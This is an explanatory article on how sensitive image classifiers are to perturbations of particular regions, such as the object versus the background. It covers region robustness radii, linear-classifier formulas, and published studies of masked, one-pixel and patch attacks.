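# Feature-level adversarial robustness: which parts of an image a classifier relies on, and why it can depend on the background

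## What does it mean to say that a classifier relies on part of an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "traffic light". Its feature-level adversarial robustness is how much someone has to change one part of a picture, such as the sky or the animal in the foreground, before the classifier gives a different answer. Ordinary adversarial robustness concerns changes anywhere in the picture. Researchers look at the parts separately because the answer sometimes depends on the wrong part. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give a simple example in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier can then label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and nobody could tell from its accuracy on that class that anything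 was wrong.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all, and researchers usually scale each one to lie between 0 and 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which transform the list layer by layer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic design, in which each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, commonly replacing it with zero if it is negative. The last layer has one unit per class. Each unit's output is the score for its class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Many networks also rescale the scores into positive numbers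 that add up to one, which people report as the classifier's "confidence".

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its nearest rival. If "cow" gets 5.0 and the runner-up, "horse", gets 3.8, the margin is 1.2. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, write it with confidences in place of raw scores:

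$$g(x,c)=\min_{c'\neq c}\,\bigl[N(x,c)-N(x,c')\bigr]$$

Here $N(x,c)$ is the network's confidence that picture $x$ belongs to class $c$. The decision stands as long as the margin stays above zero.

The gradient of the margin has one entry for each number in the picture. Each entry is the rate at which the margin would rise if that number rose slightly. If the entry for some green value is −3, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.03. This figure is approximate because the gradient gives the rates for the original picture, and they shift as the picture changes.

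Nudging every pixel value in the direction that lowers the margin can often flip the classifier's decision with a change too slight for a person to notice. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues count an altered image as an adversarial example if it lies within a set distance of the original, a person would still give it the original label, and the network gives it a different one. In one case from Wu and colleagues, a perturbation of size 0.88 changed a traffic-sign classifier's output from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

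Whether 0.88 is small depends on the norm, the rule that measures the size of a change. Three are in wide use. L0 counts the changed pixels. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel. They can disagree badly, as three invented changes to a grey-scale picture of 224 by 224 pixels show:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
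|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels change by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel changes by 1/255, one step in an ordinary image file | 50,176 | 0.88 | 0.004 |

The three changes are nearly the same size under L2, but the single white pixel is by far the smallest under L0 and by far the largest under L-infinity. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm is stated. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the number of pixels changed.) *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which builds attacks for all three measures, acknowledges that no such measure perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

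### Parts of a picture

A region is a set of pixels treated as one unit. Wu and colleagues divide a photograph into sky, trees, cat and grass, with every pixel in exactly one region. A person can draw the boundaries by hand, or a program can find them by segmenting the image or grouping similar pixels. For many purposes, two regions are enough. The object is the pixels of the thing that the label names, and the background is all the other pixels. If the object is drawn roughly, it can include some of the background. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect classifiers, treats everything inside a rectangular box as the object, which for a standing cow would include the grass between its legs.

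A separate distinction, between core and spurious features, is about patterns instead of places. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a core feature is a pattern that is part of the class object, like fur for an otter. A picture can lack a spurious feature and still belong to the class, and pictures of other classes can have it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) adds that spurious features tend to occur together with the object, so using them can help a classifier in training. It also notes that even its more formal definition is incomplete, because it omits other factors that may link the features to the label. Background and spurious features overlap a good deal but aren't the same, since an ear tag on a cow is spurious but lies inside the cow's outline.

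### Sensitivity, sufficiency and necessity

If a classifier labels a picture of a cow standing on grass "cow", someone might claim that it relies on the grass. They could mean that small changes to the grass can change the label (sensitivity). They could mean that the grass alone, with the cow hidden, still produces "cow" (sufficiency). Or they could mean that removing or replacing the grass, with the cow left in view, changes the label (necessity).

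It is easy to build a classifier for which these come apart. Suppose the margin in favour of "cow" is

$$m = 3c + 2g - 1$$

where $c$ is the response of an internal detector for cow shapes and $g$ the response of a detector for grass texture. Each is 1 when its region is in plain view and 0 when a mask covers it. Suppose also that the texture detector depends on fine detail, which a tiny perturbation can reverse, while the shape detector depends on a coarse outline, which a perturbation of the same size hardly touches.

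| Input | $c$ | $g$ | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1 | 1 | 4 | cow |
| Cow only | 1 | 0 | 2 | cow |
| Grass only | 0 | 1 | 1 | cow |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0 | −1 | not cow |
| Whole picture, grass perturbed | 1 | −2 | −2 | not cow |
| Whole picture, cow perturbed | 0.8 | 1 | 3.4 | cow |

The cow and the grass are each sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. Only the grass is sensitive. Hiding it completely leaves the decision unchanged, but altering it imperceptibly changes the decision, because a mask removes evidence for "cow", whereas an adversarial perturbation can add evidence against it. The weights alone don't determine which regions are necessary or sufficient. If the constant changes from −1 to −4, the margin is 1 for the whole picture, −1 for the cow alone and −2 for the grass alone. Both regions are then necessary and neither is sufficient, though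 the classifier gives the grass the same weight as before.

Real classifiers behave this way too. Dabkowski and Gal searched a photograph of seals for the smallest region that alone gives a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The first showed only a bit of one seal, including parts of its face and whiskers, but the classifier was still over 90% confident in "seal". The second was much larger. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a picture of two dogs. Either dog is enough to keep the label "dog", so altering only one may not change the label.

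Each sense has its own family of methods:

- Attacks and proofs that confine a perturbation to one region measure sensitivity, and the size of the smallest such perturbation that changes the decision is the region radius.
- Tests that keep one region and mask the rest measure sufficiency.
- Tests that delete or replace a region, including those that put photographed objects on new backgrounds, measure necessity.

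Both kinds of masking test must fill the masked region with something, and the fill can affect the result. Dabkowski and Gal note that a patch of solid green may count as evidence for grass, and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass. If the meadow behind a cow is painted over in green, the classifier may keep predicting "cow" partly because of the paint, which would make the grass look less necessary than it is. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) instead fills the region with samples from a model that generates plausible image content, so the result depends on how good that model is.

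A region can also be sufficient by itself but stop being sufficient when a little more of the picture is shown. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that reproduces the original label when all others are masked, and from which no pixels can be dropped without losing that property. The paper gives such a set for a photograph of a ladybug, using ResNet50, a widely used network. Uncovering a few more pixels of the photograph (10 or 20; the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a young newt, although the network labels the whole photograph "ladybug". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) rules this out with a stricter notion, calling a set "super sufficient" only if the set and every larger set containing it keep the output within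 a chosen tolerance of the original.

### Three uses of "feature-level"

Wu and colleagues call their regions "features", so feature-level robustness in their sense means robustness region by region. Two other lines of research use "feature" to mean different things.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, build attacks with an image generator, a network that turns internal numbers into pictures. They alter those numbers to produce something a person can describe rather than faint noise. The patches they optimised to make bees pass for flies contained coloured circles, which led them to test a natural object. When they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". This is a large, plainly visible change that adds new content to the picture, so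 it can expose an association between a kind of thing and a class, but it doesn't measure how far one can perturb a region that was already there. For each attack of this type, the paper displays the six images, out of fifty, on which pasting raised the target class most, so its examples show that such associations exist but not how often they decide a label.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the true label, and robust if some correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed. They argue that classifiers learn many useful features that are not robust, and that attacks exploit these. To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each training image slightly until a standard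 network put it in another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. A fresh network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The 43.7% result is stronger evidence for their claim, because under a fixed rule the visible content of the training images points consistently to the wrong answer.

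Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the effect (62.0% and 33.4%) but found that it doesn't account for all adversarial examples. They compared each attacked network with four others trained identically from different random starting points. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255, about 64% of the successful attacks barely moved the average output of the other four. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how real the non-robust features are. It found them hardly usable for networks that learn without labels, and concludes that they are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training.

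This dispute affects how to interpret sensitivity. If a tiny change to the grass changes the classifier's answer from "cow" to something else, the grass may contain a pattern that predicts "cow" in the training data, or the perturbation may exploit a flaw specific to that one network. Most people would count only the first as reliance on the grass, but the region radius doesn't distinguish the two. Testing the same perturbation on other networks trained in the same way, as Crawford and colleagues did for whole images, would help to distinguish them.

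## How does the robustness of one region differ from the robustness of the whole image?

Both radii come from a minimisation problem. Let $x$ be a picture, written as a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let $C(x)$ be the label the classifier gives it. The whole-image radius is the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label:

$$r(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

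The subscript $p$ stands for the chosen norm. The radius of a region $S$ has one further condition, that the perturbation is zero everywhere outside $S$:

$$r_S(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq C(x),\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for all } i\notin S$$

Sometimes no change inside the region alters the label, not even turning all of it black or white. The region radius is then infinite. Wu and colleagues, whose program DeepGame estimates such distances, search only up to a preset limit and record a value just above it if they find no adversarial example.

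### Safe regions in an unsafe picture

An attacker who may change the whole picture can make any change open to an attacker who may change only the grass, so the smallest successful perturbation of the picture is never larger than that of the grass. A region radius is therefore never smaller than the whole-image radius, for any classifier and any norm. For the same reason, adding pixels to a region can lower its radius but never raise it.

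However, the whole-image radius can be smaller than every region radius. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with their photograph of a cat, measuring the size of an attack by the number of pixels it changes. Two pixels are enough to alter the label if they can be anywhere in the image. An attacker confined to one region needs three pixels in the sky, three on the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. The two-pixel attack must therefore change one pixel in each of two regions, and someone who tested the regions one at a time with a budget of two pixels would have found all four safe.

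For classifiers in general, the robustness radius of a region can exceed that of the whole image by any amount. For example, a classifier might change its answer only if a pixel in the sky and a pixel in the grass both change. Each region on its own then has an infinite radius, but the whole-image radius is two pixels.

### The exact relation for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Its margin over any one rival class is then a weighted sum too. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin from $m$ to $m+w\cdot\delta$, where $w$ lists the differences between the two classes' weights. Among perturbations of L2 length $\varepsilon$, the most damaging points in exactly the opposite direction to $w$, and it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The label changes when the drop reaches $m$. If the attacker may change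 only region $S$, only the weights in that region, $w_S$, can contribute. So, as long as no pixel hits the limits of black or white,

$$r=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_S=\frac{m}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each class other than the predicted one and keeps the smallest result. This result may not come from the class with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class may have weights that make it easier to reach.

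Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give this solution for any subspace, meaning any set of directions in which the attacker may move the picture. A region is a special case, in which the directions are the region's own pixel values. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove the version for other norms:

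$$r_S=\frac{m}{\|w_S\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For L2, $q$ is also 2. For L-infinity, $q$ is 1, so the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. This is because an attacker who may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$ will change each one by the full amount in whichever direction makes the classifier more likely to be wrong, and the effects add up.

Because regions don't overlap, their squared weights add up to the squared weights of the whole picture. Dividing by $m^2$ turns this into a rule for L2 radii, and the same step with absolute weights gives the rule for L-infinity:

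$$\text{L2:}\quad \frac{1}{r^2}=\sum_S\frac{1}{r_S^2}\qquad\qquad \text{L-infinity:}\quad \frac1r=\sum_S\frac{1}{r_S}$$

If a picture has four regions with equal radii, the whole-image radius is half a single region's radius under L2 and a quarter of it under L-infinity. The L-infinity radius is smaller because L-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel. An attacker who has changed the sky by $\varepsilon$ can also change everything else by $\varepsilon$ without increasing the perturbation's L-infinity size, whereas every additional change increases its L2 size.

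Both rules assume that the same rival class is easiest to reach from every region. If perturbing the grass leads most easily to "horse" and perturbing the cow leads most easily to "dog", the two attacks partly counteract each other, and the whole-image radius is at least as large as the rules predict.

Suppose the margin is 1.2, and the weights have an L2 norm of 3 on the object and 4 on the background. The norm for the whole image is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The radii are then 1.2/3 = 0.40 for the object, 1.2/4 = 0.30 for the background and 1.2/5 = 0.24 for the whole image. A perturbation of L2 norm 0.27 can lower the margin by at most 0.81 if it is confined to the object and by at most 1.08 if it is confined to the background, so the label does not change in either case. If the perturbation is spread over both regions in the most damaging proportion, it lowers the margin by 1.35 and the label changes.

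### Correcting for area

The background's smaller radius here does not by itself show that the classifier relies mainly on the background. Backgrounds are usually large, and a large region gives the attacker more pixel values to change.

Suppose the object covers 25% of the pixels. If the classifier were equally sensitive everywhere, the object would have 25% of the total squared weight, or 6.25 out of 25, which gives a norm of 2.5 and a radius of 0.48. The background would have the other 18.75, which gives a norm of 4.33 and a radius of about 0.28.

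| | Share of pixels | Weight norm | Radius | Radius under equal sensitivity | Squared weight per 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 25% | 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Background | 75% | 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Whole picture | 100% | 5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The object is easier to attack than its area would predict, and the background is slightly harder. The object has about 1.7 times as much squared weight per pixel as the background.

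The background's radius of 0.30 is the relevant figure for interference with the scenery, because an attacker benefits from the background's size whether or not its pixels are individually important. Comparing 0.30 with 0.28, the radius expected if all pixels were equally sensitive, indicates which region the classifier relies on more per pixel. The result of that comparison depends heavily on how much of the frame the object fills. The object has 36% of the squared weight, so it matters more per pixel only if it covers less than 36% of the picture. If it filled half the frame with the same weights, the radius under equal sensitivity would be 0.34 for each region, and the background, still at 0.30, would be the more sensitive region by either measure.

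L2 length also doesn't reflect how thinly an attacker spreads a change. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a perturbation of length 0.40 on the object changes each number by about 0.0021 on average (root mean square), while one of length 0.30 on the background changes each by about 0.0009. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes letting the budget grow in proportion to $d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so that the typical change per number stays the same. The rule was meant for whole images. If applied to regions, it would give the background an L2 budget about 1.7 times the object's, which would make the background look even more vulnerable. The rule is reasonable if the concern is whether people would notice the change, but because it gives larger regions larger budgets, it doesn't help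 find which pixels matter most.

### Testing the rule on neural networks

Over short distances, the gradient of a neural network's margin can stand in for $w$, even though the network isn't linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. To a first approximation, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the $q$-norm of its gradient. Their experiments suggest that this approximation captures most of the effect in practice. The approximation also explains why attacks are much more effective than random noise of the same size. The attacker picks the direction of each small change so that the effects add up, while those of noise mostly cancel.

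If the linear picture holds, there is a simple prediction for an attacker who may use only some of the input's dimensions, chosen at random. A random fraction $a$ of the weights will have, on average, a fraction $a$ of the total of $|w_i|^q$. Taking the $q$-th root gives

$$r_S\approx\frac{r}{a^{1/q}}$$

If an attacker can change only a fraction $a$ of the dimensions, the predicted radius grows from $r$ to $r/\sqrt a$ under L2 and to $r/a$ under L-infinity. With a quarter of the dimensions, the attacker needs twice the budget under L2 and four times under L-infinity. The radii of 0.48 and 0.28 in the table are the L2 predictions for 25% and 75% of the dimensions.

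Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the L2 radius within a random subspace of $k$ out of $d$ dimensions is close to $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the whole-image radius, with high probability unless $k$ is small. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large, which for many pictures may still be imperceptible. They extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the set of pictures on which two classes tie, is flat enough.

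They then measured the ratio on four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each. One network classified MNIST, which contains small pictures of handwritten digits, one classified CIFAR-10, and two classified ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When a quarter of the dimensions could change, the measured radius was on average 1.00 to 1.01 times the prediction. When only 1% could change, it was 1.04 to 1.10 times the prediction. The ratio varied little for the ImageNet networks, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at a quarter of the dimensions and 0.06 to 0.08 at 1%. For MNIST at 1%, the standard deviation was 0.34, which is not surprising because 1% of the picture is about eight pixels.

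Godfrey and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed instead of the distance to the decision boundary, and covered more norms. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which they tested on 10,000 validation images. For every image they drew a new random subspace, usually by picking individual colour values at random, and left the other values fixed. They then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. They repeated this for 32 budgets and 32 subspace sizes on the two smaller datasets, and for eight of each on ImageNet. An attack counted as a success if the network misclassified the perturbed image, even if it had also misclassified the original. The ResNet50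 was about 73% accurate, so the attack success rate starts at roughly 27% with no perturbation.

Godfrey and colleagues plotted attack success against budget for each subspace size. The curves differed, but they nearly coincided once the budget $\varepsilon$ was multiplied by $a^{1/q}$, where $a$ is the share of dimensions open to change. Success therefore depends on the product $\varepsilon a^{1/q}$, not on the budget and the share separately. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, was an exception. For L1, $1/q$ is zero, so under this rule the share should make no difference. That was roughly true for large shares but not for small ones, and the researchers suspect that the attack may have worked poorly in some of those runs.

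They also report that success falls sharply only when the attacker has less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold depends on the attacker's budget. Under L-infinity, an attacker with 10% of the dimensions does as well as one with all of them and a tenth of the budget. Losing nine tenths of the budget makes little difference if it was far more than necessary, but if it was only just enough, success starts to fall as soon as the attacker loses any dimensions. Other attacks have succeeded with much less than 10% of the dimensions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites one called SimBA, which perturbed as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

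### Using the rule as a baseline for a real region

Judging by these experiments, a region that covers a quarter of the picture is about as sensitive as a random quarter if the ratio of its L2 radius to the whole-image radius is two. If the ratio is well below two, the classifier is unusually sensitive there. In the worked example, the object's ratio is 0.40/0.24, or 1.67, which is 17% below two. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since ratios for random quarters varied by only about 1% on the ImageNet networks of Fawzi and colleagues.

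Neither study tested connected regions. The random subspaces in Fawzi and colleagues' main experiment consist of patterns that spread over the entire image. The subsets that Godfrey and colleagues used are closer to a region, since they leave most values untouched, but they are scattered across the picture and include cow and grass in proportion to their areas. Godfrey and colleagues note that particular subspaces are likely to be more vulnerable than random ones. Fawzi and colleagues came closest to testing a structured subspace in a demonstration that allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. This left the attacker one dimension for every 228 in the full image space, yet an imperceptible pattern of words still changed the label to "pineapple". They interpret this as evidence that the rule roughly holds for structured subspaces whose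 statistics resemble those of random ones. An object's outline may not resemble a random sample, which is the reason for testing it separately.

How far a region departs from the baseline depends on what Dohmatob and colleagues call alignment, the length of the unit gradient's projection onto the region's subspace. For a random subspace, the alignment is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which reproduces the square-root rule. In the worked example, it is 3/5 = 0.6 for the object and 4/5 = 0.8 for the background, compared with 0.5 and 0.87 for random subsets of the same sizes. If a region contained nearly all of the gradient, its radius would be close to the whole-image radius, however small the region was. If the gradient were zero throughout a region, no perturbation of that region would change a linear classifier's label.

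A difference from the baseline doesn't by itself show that the classifier recognises the object. Objects tend to be near the centre of photographs and in sharp focus, and a network might be more sensitive to central or high-contrast pixels whatever they depict. A stricter comparison would also measure the radius with the object's outline moved to other positions in the same picture. This would keep the region's size and shape the same, which random subsets don't.

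The limits of the linear approximation also matter more for real regions than for random ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to a total of 50. If pixel values were unlimited, this search would find at most nine perturbations in a linear classifier with ten classes. In the networks they tested, the distance to the boundary was still growing only slowly as they added directions. A region where the gradient is near zero may therefore still contain a small adversarial perturbation that the linear formula would miss.

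Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curves much more within these adversarial directions than within random ones. A linear rule should therefore work best in random subspaces, and the close agreement that Fawzi and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues report may not fully carry over to a region that contains a lot of the gradient. At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so the formula's estimate could be too high or too low. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, so the linear estimates should be more accurate for networks trained that way.

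The baseline also applies only at a fixed resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked several kinds of network at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the design of the networks. Their experiment varied the total number of dimensions, not the share open to attack, so the result doesn't contradict Godfrey and colleagues. But it means that a background radius from a 224-pixel model isn't directly comparable with one from a 32-pixel model, even if the background covers the same share of both pictures.

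### What the two radii conceal

A whole-image radius does not show where a classifier is weakest. A second linear classifier could have the same margin of 1.2, but a weight norm of 4.9 on the object and 1 on the background. Its whole-image radius would again be 0.24 and its object radius about the same, but its background radius would be 1.2, four times the first classifier's. A whole-image robustness test would rate the two equally, although the first is far more sensitive to the background.

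Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, found differences of this kind between individual pixels. Methods that prove a network safe usually allow every input number to vary by the same amount. Liu and colleagues instead gave each number its own limit, and made the product of these limits as large as they could while still proving that the label wouldn't change. In a linear classifier, each number then uses up an equal part of the margin, so numbers with small weights get wide limits. The sets of pictures proved safe this way had larger volumes than those with a uniform limit, and the volumes were larger still for networks trained to be robust. A uniform limit has to suit the most sensitive pixels, so it doesn't show how much further the others could vary. The individual limits aren't region radii, though, because all the numbers may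 vary at once.

Region radii have a different weakness: they depend on how the picture is divided. In the original example, the background has a radius of 0.30 and the object 0.40. Cutting the background into four pieces with equal weight gives each piece a norm of 2 and a radius of 0.60. The object now has the smallest radius, although the classifier and the picture are the same. Correcting for area fixes this problem. If the four pieces are also equal in size, each has a radius 1.08 times what equal sensitivity would predict, the same ratio as for the undivided background.

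The correction doesn't help if the sensitivity is uneven within a region. Suppose most of the background's weight lies in a strip of grass around the cow's feet that covers 5% of the picture and has a norm of 3.5. The strip alone has a radius of 0.34, compared with the 1.07 its area would predict, and the rest of the background has a radius of 0.62. Pixel for pixel, the strip matters nearly seven times as much as the cow, which averaging over the whole background had hidden. If someone outlines the cow with a loose box that includes the strip, the "object" radius drops from 0.40 to 0.26 and the "background" radius rises from 0.30 to 0.62. The classifier would then appear to depend mainly on the cow, even though much of the sensitivity inside the box is to the grass.

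## How is the smallest decision-changing perturbation of a region found?

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by a weight norm gives the region radius exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on the radius. If an attack changes the label with a perturbation of size 0.5 on the grass, the grass's radius is at most 0.5. If a proof rules out every label-changing perturbation of the grass up to size 0.2, the radius is more than 0.2. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded with a perturbation of the same size. For this reason, Huang and colleagues say that attack techniques cannot directly certify a network. Their survey calls a guarantee "anytime" if a method provides both an upper and a lower bound and can keep improving them until they meet.

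A region radius is never smaller than the whole-image radius, so some bounds apply to both. A proof that covers changes anywhere in the picture also covers changes to the grass, and an attack on the grass is also an attack on the picture, but neither holds in reverse. In the cat photograph from Wu and colleagues, changing two pixels can alter the label, so a whole-image proof can cover at most one changed pixel, although the grass can withstand four.

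### Masked attacks

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, and a mask is enough to confine one to a region. The mask $M$ has one entry for each value in the picture, 1 inside the region and 0 outside. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) gives the altered picture as $x+N\odot M$, where $x$ is the original picture, $N$ is the perturbation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The only change projected gradient descent needs is to set every gradient entry outside the region to zero before each step, so that only the region's values change.

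A run at one budget gives only a success or a failure, so estimating a radius takes several runs. Suppose the attack succeeds at 0.40, fails at 0.20, succeeds at 0.30 and fails at 0.25. The upper bound on the radius is then 0.30. The two failures don't provide a lower bound, so the true radius could still be 0.15.

Running an ordinary whole-image attack and erasing whatever falls outside the region is a poor way to find the region's smallest decision-changing perturbation. In the linear example with radii of 0.40 for the object, 0.30 for the background and 0.24 for the whole image, the smallest whole-image attack puts a perturbation of length 0.19 on the background. On its own, this part lowers the margin by only 0.77 of the 1.2 needed to change the decision. For a linear classifier, scaling it up to length 0.30 is enough. In a neural network, the gradient on the background also depends on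 the object's pixels, so the background part may point in the wrong direction once the object's original pixels are restored.

### Attacks on the background alone

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, attacked only the backgrounds of nine photographs classified by Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They used a second network to draw a box around each object, then ran projected gradient descent on only the pixels outside the box. The mean confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among the top ten answers for any of the altered images. Inception v3 classified a snail as a bakery, a great white shark as a parachute and a triceratops as a coral reef, although the altered photographs look almost identical to the originals.

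Nine images are too few to estimate a success rate. The classifier had already mistaken one of them, a kite, for an umbrella before the attack, so the attack overturned only eight correct answers. The boxes were imperfect, and a few of the altered pixels belonged to the objects. Rothberg and colleagues don't state how far each pixel could move, so this experiment doesn't give a value for the background radius.

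The attack could have worked just as well on a classifier that was equally sensitive everywhere, so its success doesn't show that Inception v3 is unusually sensitive to backgrounds either. On average, the attack changed 49% of the pixels, from 16% for a hammer to 76% for the kite. Under the linear rule for L-infinity, an attacker who controls a random half of the pixels needs only twice the budget of one who controls them all. Twice the budget can still be imperceptible because ordinary networks have such small whole-image radii.

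Rothberg and colleagues also attacked classifiers of small images, this time changing only the pixels outside the middle. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST digits, and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack had a large budget of 0.3, which let each value change by almost a third of the range from black to white. Crawford and colleagues' larger budget was 8/255, or about a tenth of that.

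The CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled more than half of the images correctly at this budget, which suggests that the outer pixels affect it much less than the middle ones. Rothberg and colleagues report losses for normally trained networks that support this. On CIFAR-10, the loss reached 54.0 when the attacker could change every pixel, but only 3.0 when the attacker had to leave the middle alone. On MNIST, where the outer part of most pictures is blank, the losses were much closer, at 68.2 and 61.8. Rothberg and colleagues don't give the size of the protected middle, so the attack may have reached the ends of some digits' strokes.

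Attacking both regions with the same budget is a better test of which is more fragile. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, did this by changing a single pixel to any colour, either on the object or in the background. For each of three networks, they chose 500 CIFAR-10 test images at random and outlined the objects with a semi-automatic tool. They searched for the pixel by differential evolution, which combines candidates from a population and keeps the better ones, without using gradients. The table gives the share of images on which the attack changed the label.

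| Network | Pixel anywhere | Pixel on the object | Pixel in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

On all three networks, attacks on the object succeeded about twice as often as attacks on the background. Hardly any images were vulnerable only in the background. On VGG-16, such images made up at most about 2% of the total (43.4% minus 41.6%), since a single pixel must lie in either the object or the background.

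Such a search can miss attacks that exist. On VGG-16 backgrounds, Wang and colleagues succeeded on 51.4% of images when they could change up to three pixels, but on only 48.2% when they could change up to five. Any attack allowed under the three-pixel limit is also allowed under the five-pixel limit, so the five-pixel search must have missed some, and the true success rates are higher than the measured ones.

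The way a perturbation is measured may also affect which region looks fragile. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares ordinary L2 attacks with attacks that limit a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people. The second kind put more of their change in the background.

### Visible patches and uneven budgets

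Other attacks allow visible changes, as long as they stay off the object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, with a pattern optimised to make Inception v3 choose a particular class. They made patterns for 14 target classes and pasted each one into the bottom right corner of 100 photographs that they hadn't used to create it. The classifier chose the target class in 74.1% of cases, and its original answer changed in 78.9%. These rates rose to 89% and 100% when pixel values could go beyond the range from black to white, but those results don't apply to the region radius as defined here, because no real picture contains such values.

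Each success within the normal range shows that the corner has an L0 radius of at most 1,764 pixels and an L-infinity radius of at most 1. These bounds are weak, since a pixel value can't change by more than 1. They also don't show that the classifier was using the corner before the patch was added. Many of the patterns contained fur, eyes or something like a miniature of the target class, so they acted more like an added object than a change to the background. "Baseball" worked as a target on almost every kind of photograph, while "volcano" worked on very few. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive local structure are easier to fit into a small square.

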